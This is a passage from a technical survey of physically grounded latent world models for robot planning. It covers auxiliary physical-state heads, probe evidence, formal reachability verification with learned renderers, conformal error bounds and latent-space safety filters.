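Several groups in 2026 tried a lighter approach that needs no equations. They kept the unlabelled latent state of a LeWM-type model and added small output networks, or heads, that predict physical quantities from it during training. The training loss therefore penalizes the encoder for dropping those quantities. They discarded the heads after training.

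In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built PSG-JEPA by adding two heads to LeWM. One head predicts the robot's joint angles, gripper state and hand pose from a single latent state. The other predicts how far the joints turned between two latent states, up to three steps apart. On a cube-moving task, the hand rotation predicted by probes had a correlation with the true rotation of at most 0.11 for LeWM, compared with 0.94 (linear probe) and 0.98 (MLP probe) for PSG-JEPA.

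Neither head predicts gripper velocity, but the MLP probe's correlation for it still rose from 0.47 to 0.76. However, the gripper's state was a target, and a probe given two latent states can estimate velocity from the change in the gripper's state. A version of LeWM trained to predict the robot's actions reached 0.73, so most of the gain did not require physical labels.

Yan and colleagues then removed one head at a time. After five epochs of training, they tested planning with a small network that chooses actions from the current and goal latent states.

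| Heads used in training | Linear readout of robot state (r) | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| None (LeWM) | 0.68 | 80.7% |
| State | 0.93 | 81.3% |
| Change in joint angles | 0.69 | 93.3% |
| Both | 0.94 | 95.0% |

The state head produced nearly all of the improvement in readout but almost none of the improvement in planning. The other head probably helped planning because it solves nearly the same problem as the planner, finding the movement that connects two latent states.

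This planner doesn't use the world model's predictor, so Yan and colleagues tested rollouts separately. After 30 steps, PSG-JEPA's error in latent space was 67% lower than LeWM's on the cube task and 39% lower on a task with several objects. On a real two-armed robot, policies built on PSG-JEPA's encoder succeeded in 79.3% of trials, compared with 60.0% for policies built on LeWM's. Those trials are good evidence that PSG-JEPA's encoder is more useful, but they do not test the predictor's physics.

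In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu and colleagues used two heads that each take a pair of latent states. One predicts the action between them (inverse dynamics), and the other predicts the full physical state, including velocity (state alignment). Adding the state head raised planning success from 63% to 85% on Reacher, 83% to 98% on Push-T, and 94% to 100% on Two-Room. The rise on the cube task, from 85% to 87%, is too small to distinguish from noise. Without the state head, the model scored below LeWM's published 86% on Reacher, so part of the Reacher gain only recovered performance lost by replacing LeWM's regularizer with inverse dynamics.

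Physical targets helped most when the original model had lost an object altogether. Zhu and colleagues report that LeWM succeeded in 1.1% of attempts on the 3-Balls task. Success rose to 73.6% with a physical target on encoded latent states, and to 81.2% when the target also applied to predicted latent states. On Push-T, where LeWM already reached 91.2%, the same additions raised success to 94.4% and 95.2%.

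### A readable state that is no easier to forecast

*JEPA-x* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest counter-evidence. It compares models trained on 22 combinations of objects and tasks, such as stacking, inserting and tossing. One model had only LeWM's visual objective, another also had to predict the physical state, and a third, JEPA-x, used physical states in a different way.

JEPA-x has an image encoder and a second encoder that turns the simulator's record of object shapes and poses into a separate latent state. One predictor advances both latent states under the same actions. Training compares each prediction with both encodings of the next moment, so a prediction made from images has to match the encoded physical state as well as the encoded image. Wen and colleagues discard the second encoder after training.

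To test whether a latent state was easy to forecast, the researchers froze each visual encoder and trained a new predictor on it. Drift is the predictor's rollout error relative to that of a baseline that assumes nothing changes, so lower is better.

| Training | Object position (R²) | Drift | Control success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 0.978 | 0.361 | 53.6% |
| With physical-state target | 0.991 | 0.373 | 53.7% |
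| JEPA-x | 0.978 | 0.104 | 78.2% |

The state target made position easier to read without improving forecasts or control. Training the head to predict the next physical state, or the change in state, didn't help either. JEPA-x improved both forecasts and control without improving readout. When Wen and colleagues paired each video with the physical record of a different episode, control success fell to 3.6%, so the benefit depended on the physical information, not just the extra network.

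Different starting points may explain why these results differ from the gains that other studies found with physical targets. In the 22-part suite, a probe could already read position with an R² of 0.978, so the target could add little. On a single cube-moving task, the same kind of target raised R² from 0.879 to 0.983, cut drift from 0.507 to 0.393, and increased success from 64.9% to 70.2%. A physical target probably helps when the latent state lacks the quantity, and helps much less when the quantity is present but its movement through the latent space is hard to predict.

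Extra training can also be mistaken for a benefit of physical targets. Cheung and He ran their five extra epochs of Push-T training both with and without a physical-state head. With the head, one-step error fell by 42% and planning success rose by 3.6 percentage points. Without it, error fell by 40% and success rose by 4.9 points. They could not distinguish the two versions on any measure. If they had compared the model with the head only to the original model, they would have credited the head with an improvement that came from the extra training.

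### Training to the probe

Training a model to predict a physical quantity makes a later probe of that quantity weaker evidence, as with Delta-JEPA's action decoder. Once developers add a head that predicts a puck's drag, the encoder can lower its loss by making drag readable, whether or not the predictor needs it. Cheung and He call better readout under these conditions "close to guaranteed by construction" and treat it as a check that their intervention took effect, not as a result.

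The predictor may still ignore or misuse a physical quantity that has been built into the latent state. With Tan and colleagues' coordinate targets in PokeWorld, drag became readable from the latent state, but forecasts responded to it in the wrong direction.

If a safety monitor uses the probe's readout to estimate speed, the readout's error on new recordings is still a valid measure of its accuracy. But the developer can no longer treat the readout as a sign that the model discovered the physics on its own. The test also can't reveal errors that the training and test labels share. If a motion-capture system places every object 5 millimetres too far left, a model trained on its labels will make the same error and still score perfectly.

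More independent evidence has to come from something the training did not target. Developers can hold back a quantity that is hard to calculate from the others, test on drags outside the training range, or change the drag and check whether the forecast changes correctly. Wen and colleagues' new-predictor test also helps, because training the physical head did not directly optimize for it.

Another solution is to train the world model without physical labels. *SkyJEPA* (2026) describes a model for quadrotors (four-rotor drones). Its developers train the latent dynamics first, then train a prober that converts latent rollouts into physical trajectories, without letting the prober's training signal change the latent dynamics. The prober contains equations for how position and orientation follow from the drone's motion, and uses the latent state to correct for effects those equations omit.

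The readout cannot reshape the latent state, but the prober has its own physics equations. An accurate trajectory may come more from these equations than from the latent rollout. Running the same equations without the latent corrections would show how much the world model contributes.

### Gravity as a named input

*Semigroup-JEPA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces SG-JEPA, an extension of LeWM that takes a physical parameter, the strength of gravity, as an input alongside each action. Training runs the predictor for five steps on its own output and penalizes the error at every step, so both networks learn from accumulated errors.

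The name refers to the rule that forecasts over successive intervals should compose. Predicting 0.1 seconds ahead and then another 0.2 should give the same result as predicting 0.3 seconds ahead. SG-JEPA meets this rule automatically because it makes every longer forecast by repeating the same short one, and its loss has no separate term for composition. The rule is also a weak test of physics. For a gliding puck,

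e^(−0.1γ) · e^(−0.2γ) = e^(−0.3γ)

holds for every drag γ, including a wrong one. Composition can expose contradictions in a model that forecasts different horizons with separate networks, but a model can be perfectly consistent and wrong.

Having gravity as a named input allows a better test. A ball thrown upward at speed v returns after a time 2v/g, where g is the strength of gravity, so doubling g should halve the flight time in the forecast. Liu and colleagues ran a related check by giving the predictor false values of gravity for recorded motions. The error was lowest with the true value and generally grew with larger mismatches, so the predictor does use the input.

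SG-JEPA predicted a flying ball's position with about 34% less error than DINO-WM and 50% less than LeWM, averaged over values of gravity mostly outside the core of the training range. A robot arm using a separate policy trained on SG-JEPA's encoder caught a ball in 23.3% of attempts, compared with 9.5% for DINO-WM. SG-JEPA kept its advantage when new predictors were trained on frozen encoders, which suggests that its encoder is responsible. But in another swap, reported in the paper's introduction, replacing the predictor hurt performance and replacing the encoder did not, so the source of the gain remains unclear.

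A named input does not guarantee correct forecasts for values the model has not seen. For a simplified linear model of free flight, Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the one-step error that grows in proportion to

√(1 + (g − μ)²/σ²),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of gravity in training. With μ = 4 and σ = 0.5, the bound at g = 8 is about eight times the bound at g = 4. The robot also needs to be told the value. That is easy for gravity, but a robot that meets an unfamiliar box has to infer its friction, which SG-JEPA does not attempt.

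### When the assumed physics is incomplete

Named variables make errors easier to locate. If a robot misses a puck, the developer can compare the model's estimates of the puck's position, speed and drag with measurements and see which one is wrong. But this only works for quantities the model represents explicitly. JEPA-x's physical record describes rigid objects by shape, size and pose. It has no entries for mass or friction, or for deformable objects such as a squashed sponge or a folded towel.

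Wrong equations are harder to detect than missing variables because a learned parameter can compensate for the error. Suppose a puck slows by a constant 10 centimetres per second every second, as under dry friction, but the developer's equation assumes drag proportional to speed. If the recordings mostly show pucks moving at about 20 centimetres per second, training will find a drag of about 0.5 per second, which gives the right deceleration at that speed. The value looks plausible, and short forecasts match the recordings. But the model predicts that a puck released at 20 centimetres per second will glide 40 centimetres, whereas the real puck stops after 20.

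A model that omits contact fails more abruptly. With only the equations for free gliding, it predicts that the puck will pass straight through a wall, however accurately the encoder measures the puck's position. Wear also makes a correct model wrong over time. If a rougher underside raises a puck's drag from 1 to 1.5 per second, a model with the old value still predicts a glide of 20 centimetres, but the puck stops after about 13. A developer would have to measure the drag again or let the robot re-estimate it during use.

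One remedy is to add a neural network that learns whatever the equations leave out. *SJEPA* (2026) splits the latent dynamics into a compact formula and a neural correction. The correction can make forecasts accurate again, but it is as hard to inspect as any other network. It can also hide a wrong parameter. If the drag is too low, a correction that slows the puck can produce the same forecast as the right drag alone. Penalizing large corrections during training makes this less likely.

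It also helps to record the size of the correction while the robot works. If it is small during free motion and jumps whenever the finger touches the puck, the equations probably lack a good description of contact. Developers can then restrict the physical guarantees to free motion or improve the equations. Formal verification needs the same care, because a proof that the puck never exceeds a given speed may not hold for the real puck if the equations omit something that affects its motion.

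## Formal verification with a learned model in the loop

Probes, rollout comparisons and replay tests all check a finite number of cases. Formal verification aims to prove that a system meets a requirement from every starting state in a given set. The main method is reachability analysis. A verifier takes a box of initial states and computes an enclosure, a set that is certain to contain every state the system can enter one step later. It repeats this from each enclosure up to a chosen horizon. If no enclosure overlaps the unsafe states, the system stays safe up to that horizon wherever in the original box it starts.

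### Stopping a car with interval arithmetic

One of the test problems of Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, is simple enough to work by hand. A car approaches a stopped vehicle. Its state is the distance d in metres and the speed v in metres per second, and every tenth of a second they change to

d' = d − 0.1v and v' = v − 0.1·(9u + 0.42),

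where u is the brake command, between 0 and 1, and the speed cannot fall below zero. The car must never hit the other vehicle, and it must stop no more than 3.5 metres away.

Suppose the car starts 6.0 to 6.2 metres away at 6.0 to 6.2 metres per second, and the verifier has established that the controller's brake command always lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The next distance is shortest if the car starts at the nearest point and the highest speed, which gives 6.0 − 0.62 = 5.38 metres. It is longest if the car starts at the farthest point and the lowest speed, which gives 6.2 − 0.60 = 5.60 metres. The next speed is lowest with the lowest starting speed and the hardest braking, 6.0 − 0.1·(6.3 + 0.42) = 5.33 metres per second, and highest with the highest starting speed and the gentlest braking, 6.2 − 0.1·(4.5 + 0.42) = 5.71 metres per second. The verifier starts the next step from these ranges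 of distance and speed.

| Step | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 to 6.20 | 6.00 to 6.20 |
| 1 | 5.38 to 5.60 | 5.33 to 5.71 |
| 2 | 4.81 to 5.07 | 4.66 to 5.22 |
| 4 | 3.82 to 4.20 | 3.31 to 4.23 |
| 8 | 2.42 to 3.28 | 0.62 to 2.26 |
| 13 | 1.78 to 3.22 | 0 |

Every car in the box stops between 1.78 and 3.22 metres from the obstacle, which proves that both requirements are met. But the range of distances has grown from 20 centimetres to 1.44 metres, and part of that growth is an artifact of the method. To get the lowest speed, the verifier paired the slowest car with the hardest braking, although a sensible controller brakes harder when the car is faster. If the first command rose steadily from 0.5 at 6.0 metres per second to 0.7 at 6.2, the true speeds after one step would span only 0.02 metres per second, not 0.38. Because the enclosure is a box, it contains combinations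 of distance and speed that never occur. The next step treats them all as possible and adds its own overestimate.

If the verifier overestimates the range of possible outcomes by too much, it can't determine whether the system is safe. For example, if it could only establish that the brake command lies between 0.3 and 0.9, the lower limit on distance would be −0.47 metres. That range includes a collision, but the collision may be only a result of the overestimate, so the verdict is "unknown".

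A verifier can tighten its bounds by splitting the initial box into smaller cells or by using a more precise method than interval arithmetic. Linear relaxation bounds each output between two linear functions of the inputs instead of two fixed numbers, which preserves some of the link between speed and braking. On CartPole, Geng and colleagues compared how tightly different methods bounded the safety margin, the amount by which the system meets its requirement. Interval arithmetic gave a range 0.695 wide and took 0.07 seconds per box. Linear relaxation narrowed the range to 0.013 but took 0.8 seconds. Two other methods narrowed it to 0.010, but one took 53 seconds per box and the other 15 minutes.

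### Replacing the camera with a learned renderer

The range of the brake command in the example was an assumption. If the controller works from camera images, the verifier has to derive that range from every image the camera could take at those distances and speeds. There is an equation for the car's motion, but none that maps the car's state to an image of the road.

The usual remedy is to train a renderer, a network that takes the physical state and outputs an image. The renderer replaces the camera, so the loop runs from state to rendered image to brake command, and then through the equations of motion to the next state. A verifier can compute bounds for each part.

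Researchers also call such a renderer a world model, but unlike the latent dynamics model that a planner uses, it doesn't predict motion. It generates an image from a state, the reverse of what an encoder does. In the braking problem, an engineer wrote the equations for the car's motion. A proof of this kind therefore covers an image-based controller in a world whose physics is already given, and doesn't show whether a network has learned physics correctly.

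That physics can include hidden parameters, as long as each is given a range. To allow for variation in road friction and brake wear, a harder version of the braking problem lets the brake gain, which is 9 in the equation above, vary from 8 to 10, and the constant 0.42 vary from 0.3 to 0.55. A proof then covers every combination of values in these ranges, but it doesn't cover an icy road where the gain drops to 3.

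Earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs) as renderers. A GAN takes random noise as well as the state, so it can generate many images of the same scene. The verifier must cover every noise value within some range. Since the noise has no physical meaning, nobody knows which range matches the conditions the car will meet.

### A renderer without free variables

Geng and colleagues remove the noise, so their renderer always draws the same image for the same state. Its only inputs are the state variables that affect the image. They train it to reduce two errors. The first is the pixel error, with each part of the image weighted by how much the controller's action changes when that part is covered. The second is the difference between the controller's actions on the rendered and recorded images.

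The next table compares the new renderer with a GAN. The first two columns of numbers give the width of the range in which the safety margin could still lie, averaged over ten boxes. In the hand-worked example, the margin lies between 0.28 and 1.72 metres, so the width is 1.44 metres. The last two columns give the share of all starting states that remained undecided with the new renderer, and the time allowed on an ordinary processor.

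| Task | Range, GAN | Range, no noise | Undecided | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.963 | 0.014 | 8.2% | 800 s |
| MountainCar | 0.322 | 0.173 | 1.0% | 400 s |
| Pendulum | 1.533 | 0.793 | 4.3% | 400 s |
| Braking | 1.832 | 0.477 | 55.6% | 800 s |

("Decided" includes starting states from which the verifier proved that the system fails.)

Verification left more than half of the braking problem undecided, even though the box of starting states was only 2 metres by 0.4 metres per second, plus the two hidden parameters. Geng and colleagues traced most of the excess width in the bounds to the renderer and controller networks, which contributed 67% to 78% of it on average, depending on the task. A wide cell of states produces a wide range of pixel values, which widens the bounds on the controller's action.

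This finding led to their rule for splitting cells. For each state variable, they cut the cell in half along that variable, simulate one run from the center of each half, and add up the differences between the controller's actions in the two runs. They then split the cell along the variable with the largest total. If a cell seems to contain both safe and unsafe states, they instead cut it across the predicted boundary between them. On CartPole, the new rule left 8.2% of the starting states undecided, compared with 21.9% for halving all four variables at once, which turns every cell into sixteen. The new rule often split on the cart's speed, which a single image does not show but which changes the images that follow.

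With the noise removed, the renderer produces only one image per state, so a proof about the braking car covers a single version of the road, with no change in light. The renderer has about 31,000 parameters and the controller about 37,000, based on the layer sizes that Geng and colleagues list. They expect that the renderer may struggle with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting.

### Sunlight as a named variable

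In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) keep the variation but give each free variable a physical meaning and a range. In their color version of a braking problem, the variable is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. The car's distance determines the geometry of the image, and the sun's altitude rescales and shifts the color channels. The renderer has 28,591 parameters and produces 32 × 32 pixel images. Training it on frames from the driving simulator CARLA took about 30 seconds.

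A proof with this renderer shows that the car stops in time at any altitude of the sun. It does not cover rain, because rain is not one of the variables. The verifier lets the sun's altitude change freely at every step, so the proof also covers impossible sequences, such as dawn turning to noon within a twentieth of a second. These sequences don't invalidate the proof, but they make the enclosures wider than they need to be.

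Akinwande and colleagues divide the starting states, up to 60 metres and 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. They first simulate thousands of random starts in each cell to look for a collision. If they find none, they try forward reachability with repeated splitting, and then a method that bounds several steps at once. For cells that are still undecided, they work backward from the collision to enclose the states from which one is possible in the time left, and check that the forward enclosure does not overlap the backward one.

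Their comparison is with Cai, Fan and Bak, who introduced the benchmark in 2025 along with a GAN renderer.

| Renderer | Verifier | Cells proved safe | Collision found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grayscale | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grayscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Sun altitude, color | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

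The verifier decided every cell only with the old GAN, so that result is evidence for the procedure but not for using physical variables. It also complicates the case against noise inputs. The GAN's four noise values ranged only from −0.01 to 0.01, which was narrow enough for the verifier to finish, but nobody can say which real conditions that range covers. Variables without physical meaning always make a proof harder to interpret, and whether they also make it harder to find depends on the range chosen.

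With the sun-altitude renderer, the verifier had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours. They also say they do not claim protection against rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

The color results depend on a simplified controller, in which Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original benchmark's attention network for estimating distance with a convolutional one. With 10 GPU-hours for each network, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network, 55 with an attention network of similar size, and 10 with the original attention network, which has 1.73 million parameters. But the original network estimated distance more accurately, with an average error of 17 centimetres, compared with 38 for each of the other two.

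### Checking a finite copy of the environment

In both of these approaches, a person supplied the equations of motion. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, learn the dynamics as well, which brings their method closer to the latent models that planners use. They reduce the environment to a finite number of latent states, so that a computer can go through all of them:

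1. They train a policy by reinforcement learning in the ordinary way.
2. An encoder turns each state of the environment into a short string of bits. Nine bits give 512 latent states.
3. They learn the probability of moving from each latent state to every other under each action, along with a distilled policy, a copy of the original that chooses actions from the latent state alone.
4. A model checker, a program that tests a finite model against a stated property, computes how likely the distilled policy is to fail. It repeatedly updates each latent state's failure probability from those of the states that can follow it.

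The result so far concerns only the latent model. To connect it to the real process, Delgrange and colleagues compare two distributions over the next latent state. The first comes from taking a real step and encoding the outcome, and the second from encoding the current state and then taking the step in the latent model. These are the two sides of the equation for faithfulness, with probabilities in place of single predictions. For each state, the distance between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The transition loss L is the average of this distance over the states the distilled policy visits.

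Let γ be a discount factor below 1, so that a failure t steps from now counts as γ^t. The discounted failure probability in the latent model then differs from the real one, on average over the states and actions of the distilled policy, by at most

γL / (1 − γ).

Each step can add an error of at most L, so the formula adds up γL + γ²L + γ³L + … over all future steps.

The bound holds only if rewards are bounded and the environment keeps returning to the same range of situations, which it does if every episode ends in a reset. No latent state may mix safe and unsafe states, so some of the bits are reserved for labels such as "unsafe". The robot must run the distilled policy, because the guarantee does not extend to the original. The bound is an average, so it can be far off for states that the policy rarely visits, which may include the dangerous ones.

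*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023), from the same group, changed the training to reduce the quantities in the bound directly. The new version distilled policies up to ten times faster and avoided collapse. The table shows the results for γ = 0.99, and its last column applies the formula above to the measured losses.

| Task | Latent states | Transition loss L | Failure probability in the model | Bound on its error |
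|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64 |
| Lunar Lander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 13 or 64 rules out nothing. The model checker's figure for Lunar Lander may be close to the truth, but the guarantee is no evidence of that. For the bound to be 0.01, the loss would have to be about 0.0001, over a thousand times lower than the best in the table.

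The true losses are probably lower than the measured ones. Delgrange and colleagues can observe only the state that follows, not the real distribution of next states, so they measure the average probability that the model gave to all other states. A model that correctly gives each side of a fair coin a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5 on this measure, although its true loss is zero. Dividing a continuous world into 512 states creates a lot of apparent randomness, because two situations assigned to the same state can lead to different next states.

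More data would not remove that excess, and estimating the loss precisely takes a lot of data anyway. By their formula, estimating the measured loss to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence takes about 33,400 environment steps, and estimating it to within 0.0001 takes 334 million.

### From the model to the robot

A proof about the braking car applies to a car that sees rendered images instead of camera images. Geng et al. and Akinwande et al. both acknowledge that their guarantees hold only for this substitute system. Whether the real car is safe depends on how closely the renderer matches the camera, which they measure separately by experiment.

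Akinwande and colleagues compare rendered and recorded images. On the color benchmark, the renderer's typical pixel error was 12% of the brightness range, compared with 19% for a GAN with 3.86 million parameters. Structural similarity was 0.82, compared with 0.49 for the GAN. They also plot the distances that the perception network estimates from both kinds of image. No formal guarantee relates the renderer to the camera.

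Image accuracy can be a poor predictor of the controller's actions. On MountainCar, where a weak motor drives a car up a hill, Geng and colleagues trained one renderer on pixel errors alone and another on both pixel errors and errors in the controller's actions. The first produced slightly more accurate images, but the controller's average action error on them was 0.248, compared with 0.018 for the second. Simulated runs with the first renderer also deviated from the true ones by 3.05% of the state range, compared with 0.07% with the second. Action error is the more relevant measure, but a renderer trained on it fits one controller and may need retraining for another.

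On the braking task, the average action error was 0.025. If the controller actually braked that much less at every step, a car at 6.1 metres per second would stop about 13 centimetres later than predicted. The margin in the hand-worked proof is large enough to cover this. But a proof has to hold for every image, and the error on the worst image could be much larger than the average.

The proof would also cover the real camera if there were a limit on how much the controller's command on a real image could differ from its command on the rendered one. If the difference never exceeded 0.05, the verifier could widen the range of brake commands in the example from 0.5–0.7 to 0.45–0.75. If that range held at every step, all the cars would stop between 1.39 and 3.38 metres from the obstacle. Nobody has such a limit for a real camera. Geng and colleagues leave a statistical version of it to future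 work. One way to get it is conformal prediction, which turns errors on held-out data into a bound with a stated probability.

The "real" images in both braking studies came from the CARLA simulator, so the measured gap is still between two simulations. The verification also assumes that the equations of motion are accurate, and a perfect renderer would not correct errors in them. If the brakes respond a fifth of a second late, for example, the car travels more than a metre before it starts to slow down.

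Of the three groups, only Delgrange and colleagues include their fidelity measure in the guarantee itself, and it makes the guarantee too weak to use. They also compared the return from actual runs with the return computed in the latent model. The difference ranged from 0.04 on Lunar Lander to 4.3 on Pendulum. These comparisons are informative about the starting state, but they are ordinary tests without a formal proof.

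### The distance to current robot models

A verifier could in principle apply reachability analysis to a planner's own latent dynamics model by propagating a box of latent states through the predictor. None of these studies attempts this, probably because the problem is too large.

The reachability benchmarks have two to four state variables, while LeWM's latent state has 192 numbers. Halving a box once along each of those 192 dimensions would produce about 6 × 10⁵⁷ cells. Smarter splitting would avoid most of those cuts, but V-JEPA 2-AC describes each frame with some 360,000 numbers. The networks are also larger. The renderers have around 30,000 parameters, while the models that Tan and colleagues trained on their simulated pucks have about five million, which is still small by current standards. V-JEPA 2 also relies on attention, and attention cut the number of verified cells by more than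 half in the test with networks of similar size.

Size is one difficulty, and stating the safety property is another. "Less than zero metres from the obstacle" is easy to state in physical coordinates, but in an unlabelled latent space the developer has to find the corresponding region with a probe, and any errors in the probe carry over into the proof. Named physical variables, such as those in PIWM, would make this step easier. The benchmarks also include no manipulation tasks. A cart, a pendulum and a braking car all move smoothly, whereas a finger either touches a puck or misses it. An enclosure that contains both cases has to cover a puck that stays put and one that slides away, so it becomes very wide in a single step.

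Delgrange and colleagues had difficulty at a much smaller scale. They worked from state variables rather than images and still found it laborious to distil policies that are highly sensitive to noise, citing robotics simulations as an example.

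## Statistical error bounds and run-time safety filters

Current verifiers can't handle latent models as large as the ones robots use, but a developer can still measure a model's errors on held-out recordings and calculate a limit that a new error probably won't exceed. Conformal prediction does this using only the sizes of the errors, so it works the same way for a latent state of 12 numbers as for one of 360,000.

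### A bound from 199 trajectories

1. Set aside 199 recorded trajectories that played no part in training.
2. Roll the model forward along each one and note its largest error at any step.
3. Sort the 199 errors and take the 190th smallest as the bound.

Suppose that 199 trajectories are ranked by their largest rollout error, and the 190th smallest is 8 millimetres. If a new trajectory comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. In 190 of those places, it is at most 8 millimetres, so the rollout error will stay within 8 millimetres at every step with a probability of at least 190/200, or 95%.

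For n trajectories and a permitted failure rate α, the rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. At α = 0.05, the rank is larger than n if there are fewer than 19 trajectories, so there is no finite bound.

This argument holds for any network and any distribution of its errors, provided the trajectories are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 200 is equally likely. Successive frames of one trajectory resemble each other too closely to meet this condition, so each trajectory contributes a single number.

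The 95% is an average over trajectories. If 5% of them include a collision with a wall, the bound could fail in every collision and still hold 95% of the time. A developer therefore can't apply the 95% to one chosen state or action. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. The true coverage varies between sets of 199 with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so it could easily be 93% for the set a developer uses. The 95% also doesn't apply after the environment changes, for example when wear increases a puck's drag, because new trajectories are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

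### Planning with a margin for error

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, built conformal bounds into model-predictive control. Their world model resembles LeWM but has a much smaller latent state. On two of their tasks, the encoder turns each image into 12 numbers, and the state also includes the change in each number since the previous image, which carries information about speed. Their method has four parts:

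1. A small classifier assigns a safety score to each latent state. It learns from rendered images that the simulator labels as safe or unsafe. The researchers then score held-out unsafe images and set a threshold that all but a chosen share of them fall below.
2. They compare one-step predictions with encodings of what followed. Half of these calibration data determine the shape of an ellipsoid around each prediction, and the other half determine its size by conformal prediction.
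3. The planner computes a path through the latent space and a feedback rule that corrects deviations from it. Carrying the ellipsoids forward along the path produces a tube of possible latent states.
4. The planner requires the whole tube to stay above the safety threshold and inside a region that contains about 90% of the calibration states.

If the score has to stay above 2 and can vary by 0.5 within the tube, the path itself needs a score of at least 2.5. To limit the chance of an error anywhere in a plan to δ, the researchers allow each of its T steps a failure probability of δ/T. For a 10-step plan with δ = 0.1, each one-step bound must hold with 99% probability. The chance that any of the ten bounds fails is then at most 10%, even if the failures are not independent.

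The planner was tested in simulation on three tasks. In Reacher, the arm's second joint had to avoid a range of angles. In the cube task, the gripper had to stay below 9 centimetres while carrying a cube. In the rope task, two arms had to move a rope over a bump on a table. The calibration sets contained 200,000 transitions for Reacher, 98,800 for the cube and 80,000 for the rope. The results table gives the share of trials that violated the constraint.

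| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tube | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Without tube | 0% | 69% | 31% |
| Without tube or familiar-region limit | 0% | 75% | 22% |
| Latent safety filter | 0% | 100% | 63% |
| Penalty for leaving known safe states | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| No safety constraint | 100% | 100% | 46% |

The best evidence for the tube comes from the cube task, where a planner with the same height limit but no tube broke the limit in more than two thirds of trials. On Reacher, the tube made no difference to safety. Each percentage comes from about 35 trials, and zero violations in 35 trials are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8%. The latent safety filter in the fourth row is Nath and colleagues' own version of a competing method, so its poor results may partly reflect their implementation.

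The rope task also ran on two real robot arms, but only with the planner that has no safety constraints. Planning with the tube took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step on a desktop graphics card. The simulated recordings have 20 to 50 steps per second, so a real robot would have to pause between steps or use a faster planner.

### What the guarantee depends on

*Pixels to Proofs* proves that the latent states and actions stay inside their tubes throughout one plan with probability at least 1 − δ. Nath and colleagues set the permitted failure rate to 0.1 for Reacher and the cube and to 0.4 for the rope. If these rates apply to whole plans, the guarantee for the rope is only 60%. One plan covers 5 steps on Reacher and 10 on the other tasks, or between a tenth and half a second at the recording rates. A trial consists of many such plans, and the theorem does not bound the chance that at least one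 of them fails.

Even this short guarantee depends on several learned parts. The encoder has to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones, because if a rope touching the bump has the same latent state as one just above it, no threshold can separate them. The safety score also has its own error rate, which the theorem doesn't include. The score was calibrated on unsafe images that the developers sampled, but the planner might find an unsafe state with an unusually high score.

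The tube also depends on the predictor and on a linear approximation of it near the planned path. Nath and colleagues measured errors against the full network, so their bound excludes the approximation's error. On Reacher, another network determines the ellipsoid's shape. The theorem assumes the ellipsoids along the planned path are large enough to cover those at the states the robot actually enters. This holds automatically for the cube and rope because their ellipsoid is the same everywhere.

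The main text describes the calibration data as held out, but according to the appendix they come from the same expert rollouts that trained the models. If training included the calibration transitions, the model's errors on them would be smaller than on new ones, and the bound would be too small. The theorem also requires the calibration transitions to be exchangeable with those that occur under the planner, which may choose movements that the expert never made.

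### Predicting failures that are no longer avoidable

A safety filter leaves planning to another system or a person and overrides only the actions it classifies as dangerous. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents such a filter for failures that are easy to see but hard to define with an equation, such as spilling a bag of candy.

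Their filter starts with a classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, that is positive for safe latent states and negative for failures. This classifier alone can detect a spill only after it has happened. They therefore add a value function that looks ahead:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

The maximum is over all possible actions, and z′ is the latent state that the model predicts after each one. If V is negative, the model predicts failure whatever the robot does.

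Suppose a puck is sliding toward the edge of a table. Once it is on the floor, ℓ and V are both −1. When it is on the table but beyond the finger's reach, ℓ is 1, but every action leads to the floor, so V is min(1, −1) = −1. If the finger can still keep the puck on the table, some action leads to a state with V = 1, so V is also 1. The value function therefore drops to −1 when the fall becomes unavoidable, while the puck is still on the table.

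The latent states are too large for an exact calculation or a guaranteed enclosure. Nakamura and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning to train one network that approximates V and another that chooses the safest action. Both networks train entirely in rollouts of the frozen world model, which start from recorded observations. At run time, the filter predicts the latent state after the proposed action. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, it carries out the safest one.

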